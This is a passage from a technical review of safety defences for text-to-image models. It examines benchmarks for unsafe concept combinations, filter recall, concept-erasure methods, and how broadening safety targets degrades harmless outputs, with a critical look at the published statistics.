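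Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, give a formal definition of such unsafe combinations. Let $\mathcal F(x)=1$ if $x$ is safe and $\mathcal F(x)=0$ if it is unsafe, as judged by platform policies and people. Two concepts $v_1$ and $v_2$ form an unsafe combination if

$$\mathcal F(v_1)=1\;\land\;\mathcal F(v_2)=1\;\land\;\mathcal F\big(G(v_1\oplus v_2)\big)=0$$

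Here $G$ is the image generator, $\oplus$ puts both concepts into one scene, and $\land$ means "and". In their tests, a picture counts as a violation only if it shows both concepts and has an unsafe meaning.

A builder can still name a harmful combination in a policy, such as "drunk driving", but listing them all isn't practical. A set of 1,000 harmless concepts contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, and presumably nearly all of them are harmless too.

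### Two defence rates

Zhang and colleagues built a test called TwoHamsters, named after the way hamsters fight to the death when housed together. It has 20,073 prompts and 51 concept pairs in six categories: hate speech, violence, regulated goods and activities, societal harm, sexual content, and harassment. Of the prompts, 5,851 combine both concepts in a pair and 11,702 ask for only one. The rest cover harmless combinations and requests that start from existing pictures. The researchers tested 13 models, ten of which accept only text.

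A model can pass such a test simply by drawing badly. If it leaves out the bottle, the picture is harmless, but the model hasn't avoided anything deliberately. The study therefore reports two rates. Let $N$ be the number of prompts, $A$ the number of pictures that show both concepts, and $V$ the number of those that are also unsafe:

$$\text{overall defence rate}=1-\frac{V}{N}\qquad\text{conditional defence rate}=1-\frac{V}{A}$$

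Suppose a model draws both concepts for 500 of 1,000 prompts, and 450 of those 500 pictures are unsafe. If the other 500 pictures count as safe, the overall safety rate is 55%, but the conditional rate, measured only on pictures that contain both concepts, is 10%.

| Model | Both concepts shown | Overall defence rate | Conditional defence rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 48.59% | 58.54% | 14.67% |
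| SD-XL | 76.78% | 28.45% | 6.81% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 93.43% | 9.45% | 3.09% |
| FLUX.1 | 99.35% | 1.57% | 0.93% |
| GPT-image-2, text prompt | 87.75% | 15.95% | 4.22% |
| GPT-image-2, merging two pictures | 86.48% | 33.20% | 22.76% |
| GPT-image-2, editing a picture | 41.19% | 69.89% | 26.90% |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 looks much safer than FLUX.1 overall, mainly because it left out at least one concept in half of its pictures. If it had included both concepts as often as FLUX.1 did, its overall rate of unsafe pictures would have been about 15%. Even its rate among pictures with both concepts may partly reflect how poorly it combines them, since a car and a bottle that merely appear in the same picture don't show drunk driving.

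FLUX.1 was almost certain to do badly on the final set of prompts, because Zhang and colleagues used it to choose them. They generated a picture with FLUX.1 for each of about 80,000 candidates and discarded about 60,000 whose pictures didn't match the intended concepts well enough. Annotators then checked the remaining pictures for the intended harm. The general trend doesn't depend on FLUX.1, though, since Stable Diffusion 3.5 also drew the pairs far more reliably than SD-XL and had a much lower defence rate.

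GPT-image-2, OpenAI's commercial generator, was tested on only 510 cases in each setting. The paper doesn't explain how refused requests were counted. Since 87.75% of 510 is not a whole number, some cases seem to be missing from the text results. If OpenAI's safeguards refused them, the real defence rate was higher than the table shows.

### Who decides that a combination is harmful

Most people would recognise drunk driving, but many of the 51 pairs rely on a stereotype or a religious insult that some viewers wouldn't notice. Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce their own blind spots by having a language model propose pairs from the viewpoints of people of different faiths, ages, occupations and backgrounds. Three annotators then judged the results, with a Gwet's AC1 of 0.73. This measure corrects the share of matching judgements, $p_a$, for the share expected by chance, $p_e$:

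$$\text{AC1}=\frac{p_a-p_e}{1-p_e},\qquad p_e=2\pi(1-\pi)$$

where $\pi$ is the share of "unsafe" judgements. For example, if 80% of the judgements were "unsafe", $p_e$ would be 0.32 and an AC1 of 0.73 would mean that two annotators agreed about 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, an older measure that expects more chance agreement when one answer dominates, would be only about 0.43 for the same judgements.

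An AC1 of 0.73 is fairly good agreement, but it reveals little about cultural differences. The annotators were the paper's own authors, and they checked whether each picture expressed a harm they already had in mind. Someone who hadn't been told what the harm was might not see it. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) introduces a collection of safety ratings for generated pictures and reports differences between demographic groups. For instance, Black raters' judgements of bias were closer to policy-based ratings, and Latinx raters disagreed more over explicit content.

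The large-scale results also depend on an automatic evaluator that Zhang and colleagues built. It adds three small classifiers to a CLIP image encoder, one for each concept and one for safety. They trained it on TwoHamsters, where pictures of both concepts are unsafe and pictures of only one are safe. The evaluator could therefore do well by learning that any picture with both concepts is unsafe, even one of a bottle on a picnic table with a car parked behind it. That rule would push every model's conditional defence rate towards zero.

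The evaluator's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with human ratings on 500 pictures from TwoHamsters, and 0.49 on 500 pictures with combinations absent from its training data. The paper cites the second figure as evidence that the evaluator generalises, but at that correlation the scores account for only about a quarter of the variation in the human ratings.

These problems make the exact percentages doubtful, especially the low conditional rates. The harm can still be real, because a picture can insult a group even if outsiders miss the reference. Unsafe combinations are also harder to specify in advance when their meaning depends on culture, since a new meme can make a pairing of two ordinary objects offensive after the builder has finished the defence.

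### What filters catch

Zhang and colleagues tested existing filters on unsafe FLUX.1 pictures and far fewer safe ones. The last column below is calculated from their published recall and accuracy.

| Filter | What it checks | Unsafe combinations caught | Safe cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T | Prompt | 83.07% | about 35% |
| Q16 | Picture | 52.93% | about 1% |
| LLaVA-Guard | Picture | 46.86% | about 1% |
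| PerspectiveVision | Picture | 24.74% | about 1% |
| MultiHeaded | Picture | 21.46% | about 1% |
| Stable Diffusion's checker | Picture | 0% | about 0% |
| NSFW-T and Q16 together | Both | 92.10% | about 35% |

The combined filter in the last row has the best recall, but it also flags about a third of the safe cases. Its accuracy is 89.94%, slightly lower than a filter that flagged everything would get, since about 92% of the test cases were unsafe.

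Stable Diffusion's checker caught nothing, but this isn't strong evidence about relations because the checker targets only sexual content, and only 5 of the 51 pairs belong to that category. Q16 and LLaVA-Guard did surprisingly well for filters not trained on these pairs. Violence and societal harm account for 20 of the pairs, and some of those pictures probably look alarming as a whole even though each part is ordinary. NSFW-T's high recall may have a similar explanation. Zhang and colleagues told the language model that wrote the prompts to make the two concepts interact in a way that expressed the intended risk, so the prompts may contain more clues than the names of two harmless things.

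Further training helped considerably. After Zhang and colleagues trained MultiHeaded on half of the data, it caught 90.56% of the unsafe pictures in the other half, which contained different prompts for the same pairs. On pairs it hadn't seen in training, it caught 68.26%. For PerspectiveVision, the figures were 84.87% and 69.89%. Zhang and colleagues call the detectors brittle, but both caught far more of the unsafe pictures from unseen pairs than they had before the training.

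The gain came with many false alarms. MultiHeaded's recall and F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on the unseen pairs imply that about half of its flags were wrong. Some concepts belong to several pairs, so MultiHeaded may have already learned one of the concepts in an "unseen" pair. Drunk driving, for example, would be easier to detect for a detector that had learned about cars from another pair.

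### Harm spread over several pictures

A set of pictures can also carry a harmful meaning that none of them has alone. Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, collected 1,434 such sets and as many safe ones. For most of the unsafe sets, a language model described a harmful scene and divided its clues among several harmless pictures, which Qwen-Image and FLUX.1 then generated.

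Lv and colleagues used 287 unsafe and 287 safe sets of pictures in their test. Commercial moderation services accept one picture at a time, so for these services the researchers joined each set into a single large picture. They tested general multimodal models, which can take several pictures as input, with both joined and separate pictures.

| | Unsafe sets caught, joined | Safe sets flagged, joined | Unsafe sets caught, separate | Safe sets flagged, separate |
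|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 10.45% | 4.88% | | |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 16.38% | 3.48% | | |
| Baidu | 21.95% | 3.48% | | |
| Tencent | 29.97% | 16.72% | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.54% | 10.10% | 75.61% | 6.27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.11% | 9.06% | 94.08% | 32.75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.43% | 9.76% | 86.06% | 18.82% |
| MiShield-8B | 70.03% | 3.14% | 91.99% | 9.76% |

The fairest comparison gives every system the joined pictures. On these, the three large general models caught between 59% and 71% of the unsafe sets, and the four services caught between 10% and 30%. The models' advantage is probably real but may be overstated, because they helped label the data. When all three agreed on a set, Lv and colleagues assigned the label automatically, so on those sets the models were partly scored against their own answers. High thresholds may also have lowered the services' recall, as with OpenAI's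 tool in Giakoumoglou and colleagues' test.

Lv and colleagues built MiShield-8B by training an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to write a short analysis before each decision. In the analysis, the model identifies the important things in the pictures, explains how they relate and judges the whole set. The training raised recall on separate pictures from 44.95% to 91.99%. When they left some categories of harm out of the training, MiShield still classified 86.7% of the sets from those categories correctly. This suggests that a detector can learn something general about harmful relations, though most of the unsafe sets came from one generation process and may share patterns that real posts lack.

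### Erasing a combination but keeping its parts

Concept editing seems badly suited to unsafe combinations, because erasing cars or wine bottles would remove things people legitimately want. *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Nie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces COGFD, which tries to erase only the combination.

The builder supplies one combination as a starting point. GPT-4 then proposes other combinations with the same theme and breaks each into its parts, while a second copy of GPT-4 checks the results for errors. COGFD thus still starts from an exposed concept, but a language model extends the list. In the second stage, training changes the model's response to each combination $m$ while preserving its response to the parts $c_i$:

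$$\mathcal L=\alpha\,e^{-D(m)}+(1-\alpha)\,e^{\sum_i D(c_i)}$$

$D$ measures how much the edited model's noise predictions differ from the original model's during the early denoising steps. Nie and colleagues set $\alpha=0.1$. When editing begins, every $D$ is zero, so the loss is $0.1+0.9=1$. Changing the response to the combination can lower the first term by at most 0.1. The loss can therefore stay below 1 only if the $D$ values of the parts add up to less than about 0.105, so the model's predictions for the parts must remain almost unchanged.

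Restricting training to the early steps was important. When Nie and colleagues trained on the first quarter of the denoising process, the CLIP score for the erased combinations fell from 33.13 to 22.38, while the score for the individual concepts fell only from 31.40 to 29.75. Training on the last quarter lowered the score for the combinations only to 30.97. The early steps set the main structure of a picture, so by the last quarter it is probably too late to stop two concepts from appearing together.

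They also erased 100 combinations of an object and a painting style, then checked whether the model could still draw each object in other styles and use each style for other objects. After erasure with COGFD, a classifier recognised the object in 93.7% of pictures and the style in 92.2%, compared with 98.8% for both before editing. After erasure with ESD, the rates were only 47.5% and 41.1%.

COGFD also produced fewer inappropriate pictures than five other methods on harmful themes such as drunk driving. Nie and colleagues gave each method one combination per theme and tested it on 99 others. But only COGFD used a language model to add related combinations, so its advantage may come from the longer list rather than the new loss. Giving ESD the same list would separate the two explanations.

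COGFD did less well when Zhang and colleagues tested it on SD-XL with ten pairs from TwoHamsters:

| SD-XL | Both concepts shown | Overall defence rate | Single concepts still drawn | Other pairs still drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 81.28% | 22.75% | 95.93% | 88.52% |
| COGFD | 69.64% | 37.57% | 95.44% | 74.48% |
| UCE | 65.67% | 38.60% | 93.07% | 70.17% |
| ESD | 66.85% | 39.87% | 93.31% | 71.85% |
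| KSCU | 61.00% | 44.62% | 91.32% | 71.41% |

The overall defence rate is a reasonable measure for an erasing method, because the method is meant to stop the model from drawing the pair. COGFD preserved single concepts almost perfectly, but the model still drew both concepts of the erased pair 70% of the time. KSCU, an earlier method from Zhang and colleagues' group, had the highest defence rate but was slightly worse at preserving single concepts. The tests used each method's default settings, and most of the methods were designed for older versions of Stable Diffusion, so better tuning might improve all of these results.

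The starting value in the last column, 88.52%, is hard to explain. By the paper's definition, it comes from the same prompts on which unedited SD-XL showed both concepts only 76.78% of the time, and leaving out one erased pair should hardly change that average. Measured against 88.52%, every method seems to have badly damaged the model's ability to draw unrelated pairs. If the correct starting value is nearer 77%, COGFD did very little damage to them.

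## Why widening the target harms harmless prompts

A builder whose defence misses visual synonyms or unsafe combinations can add them to the list of unsafe concepts, or make the defence suppress anything similar. Either way, $R_A$, the set of prompts that the defence reaches, gets larger. If $U_\tau$ is the set of unsafe prompts, $H$ is the set of harmless ones and vertical bars count prompts, two numbers describe the result:

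$$\text{coverage}=\frac{|U_\tau\cap R_A|}{|U_\tau|}\qquad\text{selectivity}=1-\frac{|H\cap R_A|}{|H|}$$

The defence in the earlier example reached 80 of 100 unsafe prompts and 30 of 900 harmless ones, so its coverage was 80% and its selectivity 96.7%. If a longer list of anchors adds 15 unsafe prompts and 120 harmless ones, coverage rises to 95% and selectivity falls to 83.3%. As long as the new defence still reaches every prompt the old one did, coverage can't fall and selectivity can't rise. The size of the drop in selectivity depends on how many harmless prompts lie close to the new anchors.

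### Seven lists of unsafe terms

Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, measured this in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, which can summarise a prompt as an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers. They had a language model write 30 unsafe words or short phrases for each of I2P's seven categories. For each category, they found the $k$ directions that together account for the most squared length across the 30 embeddings. These directions span a subspace, and a defence can delete the part of an embedding that lies inside it, much as SAFREE does with its keywords.

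For a term $s$ with embedding $e$, and a matrix $U$ whose columns are the chosen directions, the share of the embedding inside the subspace is

$$\text{cov}(s;U)=\frac{\lVert U^{\top}e\rVert^2}{\lVert e\rVert^2}$$

If $e=(0.6,0.8)$ and the subspace is the second axis, the share is $0.8^2=0.64$. Park and colleagues call the average of this share over a list of terms coverage. Coverage differs from the share of unsafe prompts that a defence reaches, because deleting half of an embedding might make one picture safe but not another.

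If all unsafe categories had a common core, a builder could find it from a few categories and remove it from every prompt. Park and colleagues looked for such a core by comparing the subspaces of different categories. Their measure of overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and between 0.005 and 0.016 for random ones of the sizes they used. Pairs of unsafe categories averaged 0.028, only slightly more than the 0.021 for unrelated harmless categories. Groups of dog breeds, their example of related categories, reached 0.076.

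The subspace also depended on which terms were chosen. Two separate samples of five terms from the same unsafe category gave subspaces with an overlap of 0.34, which rose to 0.56 with ten terms each. Subspaces for harmless categories overlapped only slightly more, at 0.37 and 0.62.

The next test left out one category $c$, fitted a subspace $U_{-c}$ to the other six, and compared the coverage of the two groups:

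$$\text{HTR}(c)=\frac{\text{Cov}(\mathcal P_c;U_{-c})}{\text{Cov}(\mathcal P_{-c};U_{-c})}$$

$\mathcal P_c$ is the list of terms for the omitted category, and $\mathcal P_{-c}$ are the lists for the other six. If the subspace contains 60% of the squared length of the six categories' terms and 36% of the squared length of the omitted category's terms, the ratio is 0.36/0.60 = 0.6. A ratio near 1 would mean that the defence had generalised to the omitted category. Park and colleagues found that coverage of the omitted category stayed far below that of the others, and that adding directions didn't close the gap.

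Part of the gap is expected, because the denominator appears to use the same terms that determined the subspace. New terms from the same six categories would probably have lower coverage too, so they would be a fairer comparison for the omitted category. In a small test on actual images, deleting one pooled subspace helped, but not nearly enough. About 46% of the images were still unsafe, compared with 80% to 96% for plain Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the three collections that supplied the prompts.

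### How many directions unsafe terms need

A builder can respond by deleting more directions. This would be cheap if the unsafe terms varied mainly along a few of them, which is what effective rank measures. If $p_j$ is the share of the terms' total variation along direction $j$, then

$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j\log p_j\Big)$$

The effective rank is roughly the number of directions that matter, with a weak direction counting as a fraction. If two directions have equal shares of the variation, the effective rank is exactly 2. If one has 90% and the other 10%, it is about 1.4.

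Park and colleagues found an effective rank of around 22 for a single category and 187.47 for all seven categories pooled. Removing 187 of 768 directions would delete about a quarter of the space the encoder uses to represent every prompt.

These figures depend heavily on the length of the lists. Thirty vectors can vary along at most 29 directions around their average, and 210 along at most 209, so both figures are fairly close to their maximums. Harmless lists of the same length might well produce figures just as high. The two figures are also slightly inconsistent. Even if the seven categories had no direction in common, pooling them could give at most about $7\times22=154$ directions, plus 6 for the differences between their averages. One of the published numbers probably comes from a slightly different calculation. Covering more categories still clearly takes many more directions.

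### Harmless terms near the boundary

Deleting many directions does little harm unless harmless prompts use them too. To check whether they do, Park and colleagues compiled 150 borderline harmless terms, such as "boxing", "war memorial" and "first aid", about combat sports, historical conflict, action films, medical emergencies, and butchery and wildlife. They also trained a linear classifier to separate unsafe terms from ordinary harmless ones such as "river" and "teacher". It recognised 94.5% of the unsafe terms it hadn't seen in training, but wrongly flagged 3.4% of the ordinary terms and 27.0% of the borderline ones.

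The 27.0% is probably higher than it needs to be. The classifier was trained without harmless terms of this kind, and Latent Guard improved a great deal when its training included harmless prompts close to the unsafe ones. A few entries on the list are also debatable, such as "bleeding", "carcass" and "explosion", because some services would want to withhold pictures of those.

The 94.5% figure complicates the claim that unsafe terms have no common core. A linear classifier scores every term along a single direction, so one direction is apparently enough to recognise most of them. The comparison of subspaces couldn't reveal this direction because Park and colleagues first subtracted each category's average, which removed anything its terms all shared. However, recognising an unsafe term, which is all a prompt filter needs to do, is easier than removing its meaning, as a projection like SAFREE's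 attempts to do.

For a projection, the damage follows from the same formula as the coverage. If a defence deletes the part of an embedding inside the subspace and restores the rest to its original length, the cosine similarity between the old and new embeddings is

$$\cos(e,e')=\sqrt{1-\text{cov}(s;U)}$$

A term with a share of 0.64 has a similarity of 0.6, whether it is "torture" or "boxing". Adding a direction never lowers any term's share, so it never reduces the damage to any prompt.

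When Park and colleagues deleted directions, unsafe terms changed most, harmless terms near the boundary changed less, and ordinary terms changed least. Unsafe terms also kept the fewest of their ten nearest neighbours and ordinary terms kept the most, with the terms near the boundary in between. As more directions were deleted, the damage to terms near the boundary grew and ordinary terms began to degrade too. The researchers found the same order with T5, which FLUX.1 uses, and with a larger version of CLIP.

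These results concern text encoders. They apply directly to SAFREE and less certainly to methods that retrain the encoder, since retraining can move two neighbouring terms apart instead of deleting what they share. They don't apply to checkers for finished images, or to pruning and editing inside the denoiser. Park and colleagues extend their criticism to Safe Latent Diffusion because it also reuses one unsafe phrase for every prompt. But Safe Latent Diffusion subtracts noise predictions that depend on the partly formed image, and the geometry of those predictions may be quite different from that of text embeddings.

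Widening a target in picture space would put different harmless prompts at risk than widening it in text space. "War memorial" is close to violence in text, but a picture of a stone column looks nothing like an assault. Ketchup, despite its innocent name, looks similar to blood.

### What FID and CLIP scores miss

Most papers use FID and CLIP scores on everyday captions to measure how much a defence degrades output for harmless prompts. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, argue that these scores understate the degradation. Their main example is DES, which retrains the text encoder to move unsafe prompts towards a distant safe embedding.

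Yousaf and colleagues tested this with TIFA, a benchmark that breaks each prompt into questions about the picture. For a prompt asking for two yellow vases, the questions might be whether there are vases, how many there are and what colour they are. A multimodal model answers them from the picture, and the score is the percentage of correct answers. TIFA has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions, and the researchers generated one picture per prompt. The unsafe-image rate below is an average over five collections of risky prompts, and SAGE is the researchers' own method.

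| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Unsafe-image rate | FID | CLIP score | TIFA, all | TIFA, food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.6% | 17.23 | 26.5 | 76.3 | 84.1 |
| RECE | 18.1% | 17.51 | 26.0 | 74.8 | 80.2 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 59.8% | 21.85 | 25.5 | 73.9 | 82.3 |
| DES | 1.0% | 16.23 | 25.5 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| STEREO | 2.5% | 21.69 | 24.6 | 69.9 | 79.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.4% | 20.67 | 23.9 | 63.1 | 68.7 |
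| MACE | 7.4% | 24.87 | 23.8 | 62.6 | 54.9 |
| Safe-CLIP | 38.1% | 33.40 | 22.3 | 60.1 | 58.1 |
| SAGE | 1.2% | 15.93 | 26.4 | 75.4 | 83.5 |

With DES, FID improved and the CLIP score fell by only 1.0, but the TIFA score fell from 76.3 to 71.6, a relative loss of 6.2%. The TIFA score for food fell by 13.0 percentage points, although DES had learned only to avoid sexual content. Damage can evidently occur far from the anchor, so a test limited to close neighbours would miss some of it.

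The case against FID is convincing, because Safe Latent Diffusion has a worse FID than AdvUnlearn even though its images followed the prompts much better. The case against CLIP scores is weaker. The existing defences rank the same by CLIP score as by TIFA, apart from a tie between DES and Safe Latent Diffusion, so a one-point difference in CLIP score is more meaningful than it looks. However, CLIP scores did not show where the damage was. When Yousaf and colleagues calculated them separately for each TIFA category under DES, the score for food was nearly the same as for the other categories.

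Safe-CLIP's poor result should be treated with some caution. Park and colleagues measured an FID of 25.87 with it and 24.53 without a defence, and Huang and colleagues also found almost no change in either score. Yousaf and colleagues used the set-up from their own earlier paper, so the 60.1 may describe one particular version. Scores for small categories can also be noisy. For example, RECE supposedly raised the score for shapes from 58.0 to 66.7, which is hard to explain as an effect of a safety edit.

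### Contracted embeddings

Yousaf and colleagues attribute the losses to a change in how the retrained encoder arranges harmless prompts. For $B$ prompts with embeddings $z^{(i)}$ of length 1 and an average embedding $\bar z$, they define the spread as

$$S=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\lVert z^{(i)}-\bar z\rVert^2$$

The spread equals 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of prompts, including each prompt paired with itself. DES reduced the spread to 0.80 of its original value. If harmless prompts had an average similarity of 0.50 before DES, they would have an average of 0.60 after it. "Two dogs" and "three dogs" are already close together, and if they move closer, the denoiser has less information to distinguish them.

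Retraining also changed the prompts' nearest neighbours. Yousaf and colleagues listed each prompt's nearest neighbours before and after retraining, then divided the number that appeared in both lists by the number that appeared in at least one. If three of five neighbours stay the same, this gives $3/7\approx0.43$. The average for DES was 0.52.

Across TIFA's 11 categories, both measures correlated with the loss, at −0.86 for spread ratio and −0.90 for neighbours. Food had the lowest spread ratio under DES, 0.68, and the largest loss. With so few categories, an extreme case like food can account for much of a correlation.

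The experiment with SAGE is stronger evidence because it changed the embeddings deliberately. SAGE adds two training penalties to DES. One penalises reducing the spread of the embeddings, and the other penalises changing the similarities between neighbouring prompts. The first penalty alone raised the TIFA score from 71.6 to 74.5, and the second alone raised it to 76.0. Preserving similarities between neighbours may therefore matter more than preserving the spread. However, both penalties also keep the encoder closer to its original state overall, which might have helped regardless of the exact cause.

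Contraction can't explain every loss in the table. MACE edits the denoiser and leaves the text encoder unchanged, yet it has one of the lowest TIFA scores.

When the target was sexual content alone, SAGE reduced the unsafe-image rate to 1.2% and kept almost all of the original model's fidelity, so DES's losses were avoidable. Yousaf and colleagues then widened the target by adding 8,931 pairs of prompts about violence and illegal activity. SAGE's CLIP score fell from 26.4 to 24.9, and DES's fell from 25.5 to 24.7. The wider versions ran on a different model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, but both models score 26.5 without a defence, so the change of model probably isn't the reason. Widening the target removed most of SAGE's advantage over DES. There are no TIFA scores for the wider versions, but STEREO, with a similar CLIP score, had a TIFA score of 69.9%.

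### Broader words and longer lists

Instead of adding categories, a builder can broaden the anchor, for example from "car" to "vehicle". Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested this with everyday objects in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. They combined 79 objects with sizes, colours and materials to make 5,056 prompts, such as one for a small red wooden car. They applied six editing methods, including UCE, ESD, MACE and AdvUnlearn, to Stable Diffusion 1.4.

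Erasing the broad word had little effect on the things it covers. After the edits removed "vehicle", prompts for particular kinds of vehicle still gave a vehicle 92% to 95% of the time, compared with 96% before. The effect was largest for kitchen items, where the rate fell from 95% to between 59% and 66%. A broad word can work with negative prompting, which, unlike the edits, applies the word again at every step. Chen and colleagues had found that using this method to steer away from "violence" also removed most unsafe pictures of corpses and fights.

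Longer lists also worked poorly. When Saha and colleagues erased all 63 variations of "couch" in one edit, such as "red couch" and "large couch", the models still drew couches. Erasing the variations one after another worked better.

The edits also damaged concepts they should have left alone. An image classifier recognised the objects to be preserved in 92% of pictures generated before the edits and in 53% to 67% of those generated afterwards. The losses were greatest for concepts close to the erased one. Models edited to remove "blue couch", for example, could no longer draw a blue chair.

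Attributes also moved to the wrong object. When a prompt asked for an erased object with an attribute and a second object without one, the second object took on the attribute in 52% to 61% of pictures, compared with 35% before editing. For example, with "couch" erased, a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant could produce blue plants. This would hardly affect CLIP scores on everyday captions.

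These losses are much larger than in some other tests. Nguyen and colleagues found that UCE left the recognition of other objects unchanged, but their ten objects had little in common. Saha and colleagues sometimes erased one colour of an object and expected the model to keep the others, which is much harder. Their results are therefore better evidence of how an edit affects closely related concepts than of how much damage it does on average. Their tests also didn't include any unsafe concepts.

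How much an edit damages those neighbouring concepts depends partly on what it substitutes for the erased concept. In *SELECT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept the editing method fixed and varied the replacement. Replacements that overlapped with the target did little damage but suppressed it poorly, while unrelated ones suppressed it better but did the most damage to its neighbours. The best compromise was a sibling, a concept of the same general kind that is mutually exclusive with the target, such as another breed when the target is a breed of dog.

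SELECT chooses such a sibling automatically and adds others to the list of concepts to preserve. Zhang and colleagues tested it on nine objects with SPEED, a method that, like UCE, calculates new weights directly. A classifier recognised the erased object in 35.6% of pictures with general replacements such as "sky", but in only 0.5% with SELECT. Recognition of neighbouring concepts was 92.5% with SELECT and 91.6% with general replacements. Suppression can therefore improve without extra damage to neighbours, at least for objects. However, a language model proposed both the concepts to preserve and the neighbours in the test, and if the two lists overlap, the 92.5% figure is too favourable.

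### Testing on hard negatives

In AEGIS, Huang and colleagues claim that existing defences strong enough to stop visual synonyms also suppress harmless things that look similar, such as ketchup or a Bloody Mary cocktail. Scores on everyday captions don't support this claim. CAD was among the most effective defences against visual synonyms for nudity, yet its CLIP score of 30.90 and FID of 68.31 were marginally better than the undefended model's 30.85 and 68.58. These scores can miss this kind of damage, however, so evidence for the claim has to come from hard negatives such as ketchup.

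Huang and colleagues used five hard negatives per concept. Five examples can show that over-suppression happens, but they are far too few to estimate how common it is or to show that AEGIS avoids it. Even if a defence preserved all five of a random sample of such prompts, it could still spoil up to 45% of the rest, at 95% confidence. Generating more pictures from the same five prompts wouldn't help, because the uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts.

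A better test would combine methods that these groups have used separately. Park and colleagues' 150 harmless terms would be a good starting set of text-based hard negatives, and someone other than the defence's builder could add things that only look unsafe, such as ketchup, stage make-up and chopped tomatoes. Evaluators could then use questions like TIFA's to check whether each picture shows what the prompt requested. An unsafe-image detector can't do this because it may flag an accurate picture of ketchup. To support a claim that a defence spoils fewer than 5% of hard negatives, the test would need at least 59 randomly chosen prompts with no failures.

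## Defences that look for the concept in the picture, not the prompt

A defence that responds to the picture as it forms should work however a user words the request. But it still has to treat blood differently from ketchup, and nothing inside the model marks blood as forbidden, so somebody has to supply that distinction. Moving a defence into the denoiser may therefore change where it uses an unsafe concept specified in advance, without removing the need for one.

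Huang and colleagues designed AEGIS to handle visual synonyms. Other developers have used censored pictures, marked image regions or pairs of words for the same purpose.

### How AEGIS chooses attention heads

For each concept, Huang and colleagues write one short caption, such as a caption for a photograph of a bloody, violent scene. This is the anchor. They generate a picture from it and record the model's internal activations at every denoising step. They then do the same for other prompts and compare the two:

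$$S_{l,t}(c)=\cos\big(h_l(z_t^{c}),\,h_l(z_t^{\text{anc}})\big)$$

Here $h_l$ is the activation of layer $l$, and $z_t^{c}$ and $z_t^{\text{anc}}$ are the latents at step $t$ for prompt $c$ and for the anchor. Huang and colleagues rescaled the averages so that harmless prompts are at 0 and I2P prompts at 1. Visual synonyms began close to 0 and moved towards 1 midway through the process, which is the best argument for checking during generation. A prompt for spilled red paint, for example, apparently starts out like any harmless prompt and comes to resemble the bloody scene as the picture forms.

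A harmless picture can also resemble the anchor in some layers, for instance because both are photographs. To find the places that separate unsafe from harmless prompts, Huang and colleagues fit a classifier to the similarities, using 60 visual synonyms and 60 harmless prompts per concept. It is a logistic regression with a lasso penalty:

$$\min_{\eta_0,\eta}\;\sum_i\big[-y_i\log\hat y_i-(1-y_i)\log(1-\hat y_i)\big]+\lambda\sum_{l,t}|\eta_{l,t}|$$

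The label $y_i$ is 1 for a visual synonym and 0 for a harmless prompt, $\hat y_i$ is the predicted probability, and $\eta_{l,t}$ is the weight on the similarity in layer $l$ at step $t$. The last term penalizes every nonzero weight, so training sets most of them to zero. Huang and colleagues keep the top 5% of layers and repeat the procedure for the attention heads in those layers, using each head's contribution $v_m$ in place of $h_l$. They select 9% of heads for nudity and 11% for violence. In the violence test, about 10% of the heads had nearly 70% of the total weight.

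The lasso penalty itself produces some of that concentration. Over 50 denoising steps, even 30 heads give 1,500 similarities per prompt, and there are only 120 prompts. When the similarities from several heads are correlated, a lasso tends to keep one head and drop the others more or less arbitrarily. The result therefore shows that a few heads are enough to tell the two groups apart, but the remaining heads may still carry much of the concept.

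The training examples have weaknesses too. GPT-4o wrote the harmless prompts as straightforward descriptions, so some of the chosen heads may respond to the style of the sentences. Its instructions also did not ask for things that resemble blood or nudity. The labels are based on the prompts, not the pictures. If the training prompts for violence gave similar results to the test prompts, about a third of those labelled "unsafe" produced pictures that a detector would classify as safe.

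Even so, the heads did well on a fairly demanding check. Huang and colleagues took the five highest-ranked heads and looked at the 20 generations most similar to the anchor in each. For violence, 96 of these 100 generations were unsafe, and for nudity all 100 were, compared with 19 and 9 for random heads. When they replaced the visual synonyms with I2P prompts, which they had not used to select the heads, all 100 were unsafe for each concept. Random heads scored 56 and 63 on the I2P prompts, so that comparison is less impressive, but the selected heads clearly respond to both kinds of prompt.

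Whether these heads match the anchor depends on both the picture and the prompt. The most informative layers for visual synonyms were deep cross-attention layers. A cross-attention head mixes values computed from the prompt's tokens, and the forming picture determines only the proportions. For a prompt about red paint, the head can return only a mix of its values for "red", "paint" and the other tokens.

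### Pushing a head away from the anchor

During generation, AEGIS changes the contribution of each selected head at every step:

$$v_m^{\text{new}}=v_m-\alpha\,\omega\,\lVert v_m\rVert\,\hat a_m,\qquad \omega=\min\!\left(1,\max\!\left(0,\frac{\cos(v_m,a_m)}{\beta}\right)\right)$$

The vector $a_m$ is the head's contribution for the anchor, and $\hat a_m$ is $a_m$ scaled to length 1. The strength $\alpha$ is 6.0 for nudity and 4.5 for violence. The gate $\omega$ is 0 when the head's contribution points away from the anchor, and it rises to 1 once the cosine similarity reaches $\beta$, which Huang and colleagues set to 0.01.

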